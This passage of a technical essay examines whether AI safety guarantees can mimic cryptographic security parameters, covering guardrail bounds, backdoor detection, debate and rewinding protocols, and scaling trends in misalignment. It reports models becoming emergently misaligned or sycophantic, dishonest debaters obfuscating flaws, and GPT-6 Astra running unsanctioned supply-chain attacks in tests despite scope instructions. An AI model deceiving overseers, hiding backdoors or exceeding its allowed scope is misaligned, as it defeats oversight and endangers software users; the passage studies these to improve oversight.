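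A guardrail then checks each answer before release. Designers specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of H. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α. For a rare event, an increase of 0.1 in log-odds makes it about 10% more likely. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its entire deployment with the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a second threshold, A_safe, compared with never answering. This second comparison uses probabilities from the ideal posterior, so a predictor does not count as safe merely by underestimating harm.

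### Safety in the limit

In the limit result in Appendix A of the paper, the predictor approaches the posterior as training compute grows, and the guardrail's decisions approach those it would make using the posterior. If that ideal system is safe, meaning that its excess log-odds of H are at most A_safe, then the real system's excess tends to a value no greater than A_safe. A network too small to represent the posterior would never reach it, so model size has to grow along with compute.

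This guarantee gives no rate of convergence, like the one for the trained version of the earlier Bayesian oracle. The paper assumes that the predictor converges, but only in the sense that large errors become rare among the questions asked in deployment. It acknowledges that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on unusual questions, and a catastrophe could depend on one of those. The limit result also does not rule out that training produces dangerous predictors before it converges.

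### A bound at every training step

Theorem 5.26 addresses the period before the limit. It groups predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior, and uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how much training can increase that share. At every step and in every band, the dangerous share is at most C_bad times what it was in the same band before training.

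The proof is short:

1. The probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor by step t is a sum over bands. Each term is the probability that the predictor is in the band, times the dangerous share of that band at step t.
2. By the definition of C_bad, that share is at most C_bad times the band's initial share.
3. By the definition of R_shell, the initial share is at most R_shell.
4. Every share is therefore at most C_bad · R_shell. The band probabilities add up to 1, so the whole sum is at most C_bad · R_shell too.

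If at most one predictor in 10^12 were dangerous in any band (R_shell = 10^-12), and training raised that share at most a thousandfold (C_bad = 1000), the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most 10^-9. If C_bad were as large as 1/R_shell, the bound would be 1 and therefore useless.

The randomness comes from the initial weights and the noise in the updates during training. The definition of "dangerous" covers a whole deployment, so the bound does not grow with the number of questions people ask. However, the bound applies to each training step separately, so over a million steps, the chance that the predictor is dangerous at some point could be up to a million times larger than at a single step.

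### The chatbot example

To show how small R_shell might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe psychological harm to many initially healthy users. They suppose that this would take 100 safety-critical turns with each of 100 users, and that the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is (10^-2)^10,000 = 10^-20,000.

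They warn that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the share of predictors with the whole pattern of errors, however those errors are related. This matters because the same weights produce all of a network's answers. If one predictor in a million generally tended to underrate gradual psychological harm, it might make all 10,000 errors, and the share would be about 10^-6.

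The paper replies that errors this broad would usually raise the loss and move the predictor into another band. But R_shell is the maximum over all bands, including those with high loss, so the move helps only if dangerous predictors are rare in that band too. An untrained predictor may be a counterexample. If it gives nearly the same probability to every question, its estimates of harm from sending a message and from withholding it are nearly equal, and a guardrail that compares the two would let every message through. The paper argues that starting near 50% favours safety, since a dangerous miss requires a low estimate of harm. That is true of a guardrail that blocks whenever the estimate exceeds a small threshold, but apparently not of one that compares two estimates.

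### Why the dimension is not a dial

Appendix B treats each band separately, which limits the damage from bands that training soon leaves. For a band B, it bounds the dangerous share at step t by

exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_B·Ψ_B].

K_B(t) measures how well the information available to training, such as gradients, happens to pick out dangerous predictors. K_B^μ measures how much the random initial weights favour dangerous predictors compared with a neutral spread over the band. N_H(B) is the number of different error patterns that could lead to the harm. The last term makes the bound small. In it, d_B is the number of independent ways predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ_B is how much rarity each contributes. If Ψ_B and the other terms stay fixed, the bound falls exponentially as d_B grows.

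This looks like the error of a cipher with d_B as the security parameter, where d_B is roughly the number of questions to which the predictor can assign a probability. That number is astronomically large for a system that accepts ordinary language. Because d_B counts questions rather than weights, making the network bigger does not increase it. A designer could increase it by allowing longer statements or more subjects, but it would be strange if answering irrelevant questions made a system safer.

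The appendix's simplest model shows why the bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor need not fall as model size grows. A predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space of d_B dimensions, of which m_H matter for the harm. The predictor is dangerous if too large a share of its total squared error falls in those m_H dimensions. Suppose m_H is 100, d_B is a million, and the dangerous share is 1%, which is a hundred times the average. The bound is then about 10^-7,900. If danger still required a 1% share, adding nine million irrelevant questions with errors of the same typical size would lower the bound to about 10^-128,000. But the harm need not require larger errors in the m_H dimensions just because there are more irrelevant questions. If it requires errors of the same size as before, the dangerous share drops to 0.1% and the bound stays at about 10^-7,900. The exponent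 then depends on how many coordinated errors the harm requires, which the designer does not control.

A real network also has far fewer weights than there are possible questions, so its errors on related questions tend to be correlated. K_B^μ would have to account for this correlation, but the paper estimates K_B^μ only in an idealised case where it is zero.

### Which assumptions carry the result

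Bengio and colleagues say the theorem follows by algebra once the limit on C_bad is assumed. The safety case therefore depends mainly on the theorem's premises, several of which they say they have not established.

| Assumption | Role | Status in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| C_bad is small | Training does not concentrate on dangerous predictors | Argued from consequence-invariance; not directly computable |
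| R_shell is small | Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | A conjecture, not formally established for specific scenarios |
| Training is consequence-invariant | No direct signal favours harmful outcomes | A design requirement that is hard to test from behaviour |
| The ideal guarded system is safe | The target of training is not itself dangerous | To be checked or assumed for each harmful event |
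| The prior and data are neutral | Nobody has built harm into the target | A condition on how developers construct them |
| The predictor converges to the posterior | Needed for the limit result | Assumed |

The paper suggests searching for dangerous predictors across many independent training runs. Finding many in a narrow band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), likewise describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

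The argument resolves the opening objection only for goals that arise inside the predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes from too little data or compute, or agents built on the predictor. A more accurate predictor would also be more useful to a malicious person or a misaligned agent, so in those cases a larger model still strengthens the adversary.

### Letting an attacker choose the model

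LawZero's argument depends on training not selecting for dangerous predictors. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, studies what a defender can do when an attacker chooses the model. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on almost all inputs but differently on a secret input called the trigger. A model that passes every test but fails in one rare case has the same structure, even if the flaw arose in training and nobody planted it.

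Security is defined by a game in which the security parameter n is the length of the input in bits. For efficient defenders, the model's description must be at most polynomially long in n. Model size can therefore grow with n, but n is not the model size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions with yes-or-no outputs.
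2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger. The defender must tell which it is.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1−δ if some defender wins against every attacker with probability at least 1−δ. The defender can read the full description of the function f and draw further examples of its behaviour. The trigger must be random and drawn after f is fixed, because otherwise the attacker could make the clean and backdoored cases look the same.

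The main theorem relates the tolerable ε to the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs for which every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers matches some function in the class. With unlimited computation, the best achievable confidence is the larger of one half and 1 minus a constant multiple of VC·ε. This confidence tends to 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/VC.

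The defender in the proof learns many new functions from small samples of the suspect function's behaviour. The samples are small enough that most contain no altered input, so the learned functions tend to give the original answer on the suspicious input. The defender raises the alarm if most of them disagree with the suspect function. With enough learned functions, the proof's bound on the defender's failure probability is about 15·VC·ε. For a VC dimension of a million and ε = 10^-9, this is 1.5%.

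Larger models again favour the attacker in this game. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, so defending a larger model works only if the attacker alters a smaller fraction ε of inputs. If ε stays fixed as the model grows, the backdoor can become undetectable.

Computation also limits how small the error can be. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if, for some polynomial p, a defender can reach confidence 1−δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ), in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. Because the running time may grow with 1/δ, reaching an error of δ = 2^-n could take exponential time. The definition therefore guarantees an inverse-polynomial error in polynomial time, but not a negligible one.

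Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples is efficiently defendable. The class of all polynomial-size circuits is not, if one-way functions exist and programs can be obfuscated so that any two with the same behaviour look alike. In the proof, the attacker changes the output on only one of the 2^n inputs, and no efficient defender does better than random guessing by an inverse-polynomial margin. A large enough neural network can compute any such circuit, but the proof does not show whether ordinary training would produce anything as well hidden as a deliberately obfuscated program.

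Some restricted classes are much easier to defend. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input reaches an unusually deep leaf, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that if one-way functions exist, some class of quickly computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They proved this only in an idealised model where every program can consult the same random function. They left open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. A natural example of a class that is defendable but not learnable would matter for large models, because it would show that a defender can protect a system without being able to relearn its behaviour from examples.

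### Do failure rates fall with size?

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are safer. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects reported trends for several kinds of failure. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack successfully as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion weights, while models without that training showed no trend. But attacks that fill a prompt with harmful demonstrations needed fewer of them to succeed on larger models. Models also became more susceptible to poisoned or harmful training data as they grew from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, and larger models were generally more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

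Between the 7-billion-weight and 72-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which processes images as well as text, a measure of visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%, while reliance on "language shortcuts" fell from 27.5% to 4.7%. Even the improvement is slow by cryptographic standards. If two points are enough to fit a power law, the rate of shortcuts falls roughly as size^-0.76, which is an inverse-polynomial error. At that rate, reducing it to one in a million would take about 10^17 weights, more than a million times as many as the larger model has.

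Larger models can also be more susceptible to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared 13 models and found a correlation of 0.67 between size and this effect, due mainly to models with more than 200 billion weights. The smallest models hardly changed, and one 20-billion-weight model changed in the opposite direction. The 13 models differ in more than size, but another study cited in the paper found a similar gap within one family. After training on medical data, Qwen3-32B gave about 42% misaligned answers, compared with 0–9% for the 8-billion-weight version.

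These models first learned by imitating human text, which the Scientist AI is supposed to avoid, so the results do not measure C_bad. But they do show that training on one narrow task can produce many related errors elsewhere that nobody rewarded. The figure of 10^-20,000 does not account for this kind of shared cause.

The starting level of misalignment and its later change can also trend in opposite directions as models get larger. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on their own outputs with a fixed cue. The smaller models tended to comply with more harmful requests at the start, but the increase in misalignment after training grew steadily with size. Repair may work better in larger models. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts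 With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), some smaller models expressed fewer harmful intentions after corrective training, but their answers remained more harmful than those stated intentions suggested.

Test results for the newest models depend heavily on which failure is counted. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks plant malicious code in software that others rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. The testers had switched off the safeguards meant to block this behaviour,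 and the models may have acted differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

Sol and Astra belong to different model generations, and OpenAI may have changed much else between them, so the increase from 6.3% to 29.2% does not measure the effect of size. OpenAI says, however, that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. In simulated coding work, Astra's more serious violations were about half as common as Sol's. Training against known problems could lower the rates OpenAI measured without lowering the rate UK AISI measured. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. To isolate the effect of size, developers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data with the same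 method, and fix the list of failures before looking at the results.

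## The overseer's resources as the parameter

Developers can increase the overseer's resources, for example by hiring more reviewers or running more checks, without making the AI system more capable. The same is not true of data, compute or model size. The question is how much checking can achieve when the system is stronger than the people and tools that check it.

In cryptography, raising λ works because the attacker runs out of resources before the defender does. With an advanced AI system, the overseer may run out first. The system may know more than the overseer and may have used more computation to produce its answer than the overseer has to check it.

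### How a weak overseer can check a stronger system

Complexity theorists have studied this imbalance since the 1980s through interactive proofs. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines an interactive proof as an exchange of messages between an untrusted prover and a much weaker verifier, which plays the overseer. If the claim is true, an honest prover can always get the overseer to accept it. If the claim is false, the overseer accepts it with probability at most δ, called the soundness error, whatever the prover does and however much computing power it has.

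A classic example concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that decides this for every pair of graphs. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs, G0 and G1, are not isomorphic. The overseer can test the claim as follows:

1. The overseer secretly tosses a coin to pick G0 or G1, relabels its points at random, and sends the result to the prover.
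2. The prover answers which of the two graphs it came from.
3. The overseer rejects the claim if the answer is wrong, and otherwise starts another round with a fresh coin and a fresh relabelling.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one it has received. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so it contains no information about the coin. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can then only guess, and it passes each round with probability 1/2. A false claim therefore passes 40 rounds with probability 2^-40, or about 9 × 10^-13.

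The security parameter here is the number of rounds the overseer runs. For graphs with a thousand points, each round takes the overseer about a million simple steps, so an ordinary computer can run 40 rounds in less than a second. Running another 40 doubles the computation and squares the error. To keep the total error at 2^-40 over about a million false claims, the overseer can run 60 rounds per claim instead of 40. These error bounds hold only if the overseer's random numbers stay secret, because a prover that could read them would win every round.

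The same tradeoff holds for a large class of computations. Chen and colleagues restate a result by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum in which σ parallel repetitions give a soundness error of 2^-σ. The overseer's running time grows in proportion to σ and depends much more on the computation's depth (its longest chain of dependent steps) than on its total size.

### Adding human judgement

These proofs apply to computations with a precise mathematical definition. Many tasks for AI systems, such as drafting a contract, depend on human judgement. Theorists model this judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. A proof technique relativizes if it still works when the computation can consult any oracle. The best-known theorems on interactive proofs do not relativize, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover protocol can work efficiently for every computation with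 an oracle. For example, if a result depends on a million human answers all being right, an overseer who checks only a few will miss a single false one.

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, gets around this by adding a second prover. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The original theory allowed both debaters unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) instead counted the honest debater's running time, the overseer's running time, and the number of questions put to human judges.

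Their simplest protocol assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. One debater writes out every step of the computation, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the overseer checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time of order T·log T, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T. The error is zero, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

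Real judges disagree, so the second protocol treats each human answer as random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a review of studies on caffeine and learning. One debater excludes a study and claims that three quarters of raters would find a serious flaw in it. If the other debater objects, the overseer asks human raters and compares their answers with the claim. The theorem requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that shifting the probabilities of the human answers by at most x changes the probability of the final result by less than K·x. The overseer needs on the order of K² judgements, and the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5.

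An error of 2/5 is large, but the overseer can reduce it by repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome. By a standard bound, about 1,400 repetitions reduce the error to 2^-40, which works out to 35 debates for each bit of security. The constants are a bigger problem. In the published protocol, the overseer draws 192·d²·log 100 samples to settle one objection, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1, that is about 20 million human answers to a single question. The constants in such proofs are often far from the best possible, but "a constant number of judgements" can still be a large number.

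The protocol needs human judgements only during training. Once the debaters are deployed, users trust the first debater's answer unless the second objects. The proven error therefore carries over to deployment only if training has produced a second debater that objects when it should.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, the overseer has to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate, or 33 bits for a billion gates. Reading more would not make the verdict safer, because the error is already zero when the honest debater plays perfectly. The result assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not show that a real debater could find the right step to challenge.

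### Obfuscated arguments

In the 2023 protocols, a debater has to write out an argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end. Recursive debate avoids this by having one debater split a claim into a few subclaims and the opponent pick the one it doubts. They then split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until a person can judge what is left. This takes much less work, but a dishonest debater can spread a flaw so thinly across the subclaims that nobody can find it.

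*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains this with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two large random primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The dishonest debater divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows x is not prime, so both know that at least one of these subclaims is false. To win, the honest debater has to pick an interval that contains a factor, and do so again each time that interval is subdivided, which amounts to factoring x.

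If x has 2,048 bits and each step halves the interval, random choices end at a factor with probability about 2^-2047. Finding a factor with the best known algorithms takes about 2^112 computational steps. Cryptographers rely on this difficulty to protect honest users, but in a recursive debate it protects the liar, and the overseer cannot overcome it with a realistic number of repetitions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also emerged without prompting in earlier experiments.

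### Prover-estimator debate

Their remedy is to stop requiring the honest opponent to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into q subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim to pursue and must say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. This continues for d levels, and at the bottom a human judge answers one question. The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if it named the direction correctly.

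If one of q subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 1/q probability of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only 1/q, so it gains very little. Obfuscation no longer helps the prover, because a prover that cannot locate the false subclaim also cannot find a flaw in the estimates.

The estimator can also defeat a correct argument by casting slight doubt on many subclaims at once. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that are ρ-stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most x, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·x. If two thirds of all studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps to hold has ρ = 100. The prover needs only one stable way to split the claim, but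 it must know the answers to the subclaims. If no stable way exists, the protocol rejects the claim whether or not it is true, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of each subclaim's own probability, and three of the authors later found that this had introduced an error into the main theorem.

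Under the corrected theorem, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against any prover strategy, some estimator can hold the average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly. This estimator's size, measured in calls to the prover's own abilities, is of order q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question. If η = ε/ρ^(d+1), the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε once training is close enough to equilibrium.

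This error is inverse-polynomial. Halving ε quadruples the computation the estimator needs, so an error as small as 2^-40 is infeasible. Even for ε = 1%, with ρ = 4 and five levels, the factor 1/η² alone is about 1.7 × 10^11. The theorem's premises are also much stricter than its conclusion. To guarantee an error below 5%, it requires that stability fail on at most 2.4 questions in a million, and that the prover not know the answer to at most 2.4 in a million.

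The bound has two further limits when applied to a real system. It covers only the average error over a distribution of questions, so the errors could all fall on the questions that matter most. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but does not provide a way to build one, because the construction needs access to the true answers.

### Checking a single system

Every debate protocol assumes that one debater argues for the truth with abilities comparable to its opponent's. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption particularly worrying and show how to avoid it when the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small share β of the human answers change. The prover commits to all the questions and answers in the computation and proves that they lead to the claimed result. If the result is false, more than a share β of the answers must be wrong, so the overseer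 can check a random sample of them with human judges.

With β = 1%, about 2,760 random checks bring the chance of missing every wrong answer below 2^-40, whether the computation contains a million answers or a billion. When a computation's questions do not depend on earlier answers, the theorem gives a soundness error of 2^-σ with on the order of σ/β judgements. The overseer's computing time still grows with the size of the computation.

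*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that growth by using a power that overseers have over AI models but not over people. An overseer can save a model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The model has no memory of its first answer, so it cannot adjust the second to fit. One run has a soundness error of at most 1/3. Since an honest prover always passes, the overseer can reject after a single failure, and 26 runs bring the error below 2^-40. Two-sided debate needed about 1,400 runs because the honest side can lose by chance.

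In the experiment, a simple classifier of handwritten digits replaced the human judge. At an error of 2^-40, the overseer asked the classifier a median of about 76 questions, even when the computation contained 2^26 (67 million). The saving in computing time was smaller, since checking was faster than redoing the computation only above about seven million questions and took an eighth of the time at the largest size. Reaching 2^-40 with 76 independent checks also requires each check to expose a false claim about 30% of the time, so these computations presumably tolerated a very large share of wrong answers. Few legal or scientific arguments would tolerate that many. The guarantee also fails if the model can store anything where rewinding does not erase it, which would be hard to rule out for an agent with access to files or a network.

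The theorems differ most in what they assume and in how the error shrinks:

| Protocol | Main assumption | Human judgements | Honest side's computation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed human answers | One honest debater, argument written out in full | Constant | T·log T | 0 |
| Doubly-efficient debate, random human answers | The same, and the computation is K-Lipschitz | K² | K²·T·log T | 2/5 per debate, exponentially small with repetition |
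| Prover-estimator debate | Stable argument, training close to equilibrium | One per debate | q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² calls to the prover | 5ε, halving it costs four times as much |
| Single prover, independent questions | A share β of wrong answers is harmless | σ/β | Polynomial in the computation's size and σ | 2^-σ |
| Single prover with rewinding | The same, and no storage outside the saved state | 1/β per run | Nearly linear in the computation's size | 1/3 per run, exponentially small with repetition |

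The entries for judgements and computation leave out constant factors, and the last row also leaves out logarithmic ones.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

In all these protocols, repetition reduces errors that are random and independent from one round to the next, but a human judge's mistakes are often neither. If 60% of qualified judges would answer a question correctly, a majority vote among 1,400 of them is wrong with probability about 2^-40. But if 60% would answer incorrectly, because the question is misleading or they share a false belief, the same vote is almost certain to be wrong, and adding judges only makes the overseer more confident in the wrong answer.

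If most judges are wrong on one question in a thousand, the error on randomly chosen questions levels off at one in a thousand as the overseer consults more judges, so it is not negligible. The error can be much higher against an adversarial debater, because it chooses its own arguments and can build its case on questions it knows mislead people. Even when the honest debater points to the false step, the judges approve that step.

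Such a failure does not contradict the theorems. An answer is correct under their definition if it agrees with what the human oracle would say, so the soundness error does not include the chance that the oracle is wrong. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers random disagreement among judges but leaves open what happens when judges are consistently wrong on some questions. The paper on prover-estimator debate still lists systematic human error among the problems that better protocols would have to address.

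Experiments with human judges point to one source of such errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. In consultancies with human participants, judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A second judge who saw the same selection of evidence would probably make the same mistake.

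A robust computation can withstand some consistent human error. If it tolerates 1% wrong answers and people are consistently wrong on only 0.5% of the questions it depends on, its result is still right. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people. Rephrasing can help when the wording caused the error, but neither method corrects a false belief that everyone shares. To find out how common such beliefs are, the overseer would need another source of evidence, such as a measurement or the eventual outcome.

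### What happened when weaker models oversaw stronger ones

Another way to define the parameter is to compare the overseer's capability with the system's. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the outcome depends on this comparison in four games between language models. They rated the players with Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Each model had a general score, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate scores for how well it played each side of each game.

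Within a certain range, skill at a game rose roughly in a straight line with general capability, but the slopes differed. The researchers used the fitted lines to estimate how well nested oversight would work. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one, and every step has to succeed. The last column gives the estimated success rate with the best number of steps, when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general capability.

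| Game | Overseer's task | Side that gains more from general capability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a hidden enemy among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | System | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

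Debate's result looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because their backdoors were more likely to work, not because the working ones were harder to detect.

These rates are extrapolated from simplified games in which models from 2025 or earlier played the adversary because they were prompted to. Engels and colleagues also treat the steps of nested oversight as separate games, but in practice a failure at one step could make a failure at the next more likely. The numbers are therefore poor estimates of real risk, though the form of the relationship is still informative.

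Suppose r is the ratio of the overseer's strength in a game to the system's, on the scale where 400 Elo points are a factor of ten. Under the Elo formula, the overseer fails with probability 1/(1 + r). At r = 1 it fails half the time, and for large r the failure rate is roughly 1/r, an inverse-polynomial error. A failure rate of one in a million would require a lead of 2,400 points, but scalable oversight is meant to work when the overseer is weaker than the system. The failure rate may also stop falling as the overseer becomes more capable, because the model includes a level of capability beyond which a player stops improving at the game.

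One could instead define λ as the overseer's lead in Elo points. The failure rate then halves with about every 120 points, so it falls exponentially and counts as negligible, although only the unit has changed. Choosing between the two definitions requires knowing how much computation it takes to gain points. If each additional 120 points required twice as much computation, the error would still be inverse-polynomial in the overseer's computation. Cryptographers avoid this ambiguity by requiring honest users to run in time polynomial in λ, and a safety definition based on relative capability needs a similar condition.

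### Scoring the candidate

The overseer's resources do better as a security parameter when they pay for repetition than when they pay for a more capable overseer.

| Job of λ | Rounds or random checks | Estimator's computation | Overseer's relative capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer sets it freely | Yes, within the budget for human judges | Within the compute budget | No, someone has to build a stronger overseer that is also trustworthy |
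| Cheap for the defender, costly for the attacker | Yes, cost grows linearly and the error falls exponentially | No, the estimator needs more computation than the prover | No, the overseer starts out behind |
| It indexes a family of systems | Yes | Yes | Loosely |
| The error survives many uses | Yes, apart from systematic human error | No, the error adds up | No |
| It translates into a real setting | Yes, if the computation's robustness is known | Only if ρ and the number of levels are known | Roughly, from fitted curves |

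The first column is the closest match to λ so far and the only one in which the overseer can be far weaker than the system. But it applies only to claims that are precisely defined or robust to wrong answers, and only if humans answer correctly often enough.

An overseer might also have only a polynomial advantage. Suppose N hours of checking defeat any system that spends fewer than N² hours on deceiving the overseer. This fails the standard cryptographic definition, which allows an adversary to spend N³ hours. The advantage could still be useful in practice, because a million hours of checking would defeat any system that spends less than a trillion hours on deception. If both sides' resources grow tenfold, the effort needed to deceive the overseer grows a hundredfold, so the overseer's margin improves.

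Human working hours, however, do not grow with computing power. If people did the checking and the system's effort grew tenfold with each generation, the overseer would need about 3.2 times as many hours each time to keep the same margin. After four generations, an initial requirement of a million hours, or about 500 person-years, would grow to 50,000 person-years.

A polynomial advantage can also leave too large an error. If a system's chance of success is proportional to its effort, a system that spends N hours against a threshold of N² hours succeeds with probability 1/N. Over N separate attempts, it would succeed about once on average.

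## How fast the failure probability can be made to shrink

Repeated checks can make an overseer's error negligible, but a polynomial advantage may leave an inverse-polynomial error. Most AI systems learn their behaviour from examples, so anyone who wants to require negligible error needs to know which of these rates training can achieve.

### What a set of examples can guarantee

Suppose developers want a system that sorts requests into safe and harmful. Let H be the set of all rules that training could produce, and |H| the number of rules in it. Assume that one rule in H is always right, which learning theorists call the realizable case. The developers draw m labelled examples at random from the inputs the system will meet, and training picks some rule in H that gets all of them right. A short calculation shows how large m has to be:

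1. Take any rule that fails on more than a share ε of inputs. It gets one random example right with probability below 1−ε, and all m with probability below (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them gets all m examples right is at most |H|·e^(−εm).
3. This is no more than δ if m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1−δ that the trained system fails on at most a share ε of new inputs. The two error terms describe different events. δ is the chance that training goes wrong because the examples were unrepresentative and a bad rule happened to fit them. ε is the failure rate of the system when training has gone well. With ln|H| = 1,000, the bound gives these figures:

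| δ (training goes wrong) | ε (failure rate afterwards) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 10^-3 | 1.005 million |
| 10^-12 | 10^-3 | 1.028 million |
| 10^-2 | 10^-6 | 1.005 billion |
| 10^-2 | 2^-40 | 1.1 × 10^15 |

Cutting the failure probability δ from one in a hundred to one in a trillion takes about 2% more data, because the data required depends on the logarithm of δ. At ε = 10^-3, each halving of δ takes 693 more examples. Developers can therefore make δ negligible by setting it to 2^-λ, with an amount of data that grows linearly in λ. But the data required is inversely proportional to ε. Cutting ε to 10^-6 takes a thousand times as much data, and setting it to 2^-λ doubles the data each time λ increases by one. With polynomially many examples, this method therefore gives an inverse-polynomial ε.

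As with the Bayesian oracle, developers take the risk δ once for the whole deployment, though here this holds only as long as inputs keep coming from the same distribution. The failures allowed by ε add up with use. At ε = 10^-3, a system can fail about a thousand times in a million uses.

The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but real networks often need far fewer. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, ln|H| is about 11 billion, so the bound is about 11 trillion examples at ε = 10^-3. The dependence on ε is harder to avoid. Suppose a rule fails only in some region that contains one input in a billion. A million random examples all miss this region with probability 99.9%, and nothing in the data then distinguishes the rule from one that never fails. In general, m random examples alone cannot guarantee a failure rate far below 1/m.

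The exception is when every imperfect rule in H fails on at least one input in a thousand. The million examples in the first row of the table then probably eliminate all of them, and the failure rate drops to zero. To rely on this, developers would have to rule out rare failures in advance, but the backdoored functions that Christiano and colleagues studied are built to fail rarely. Developers can also search for rare failures deliberately, but then the examples are no longer random and the bound does not apply. If no rule in H is always right, more data cannot bring the failure rate below that of the best rule.

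### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

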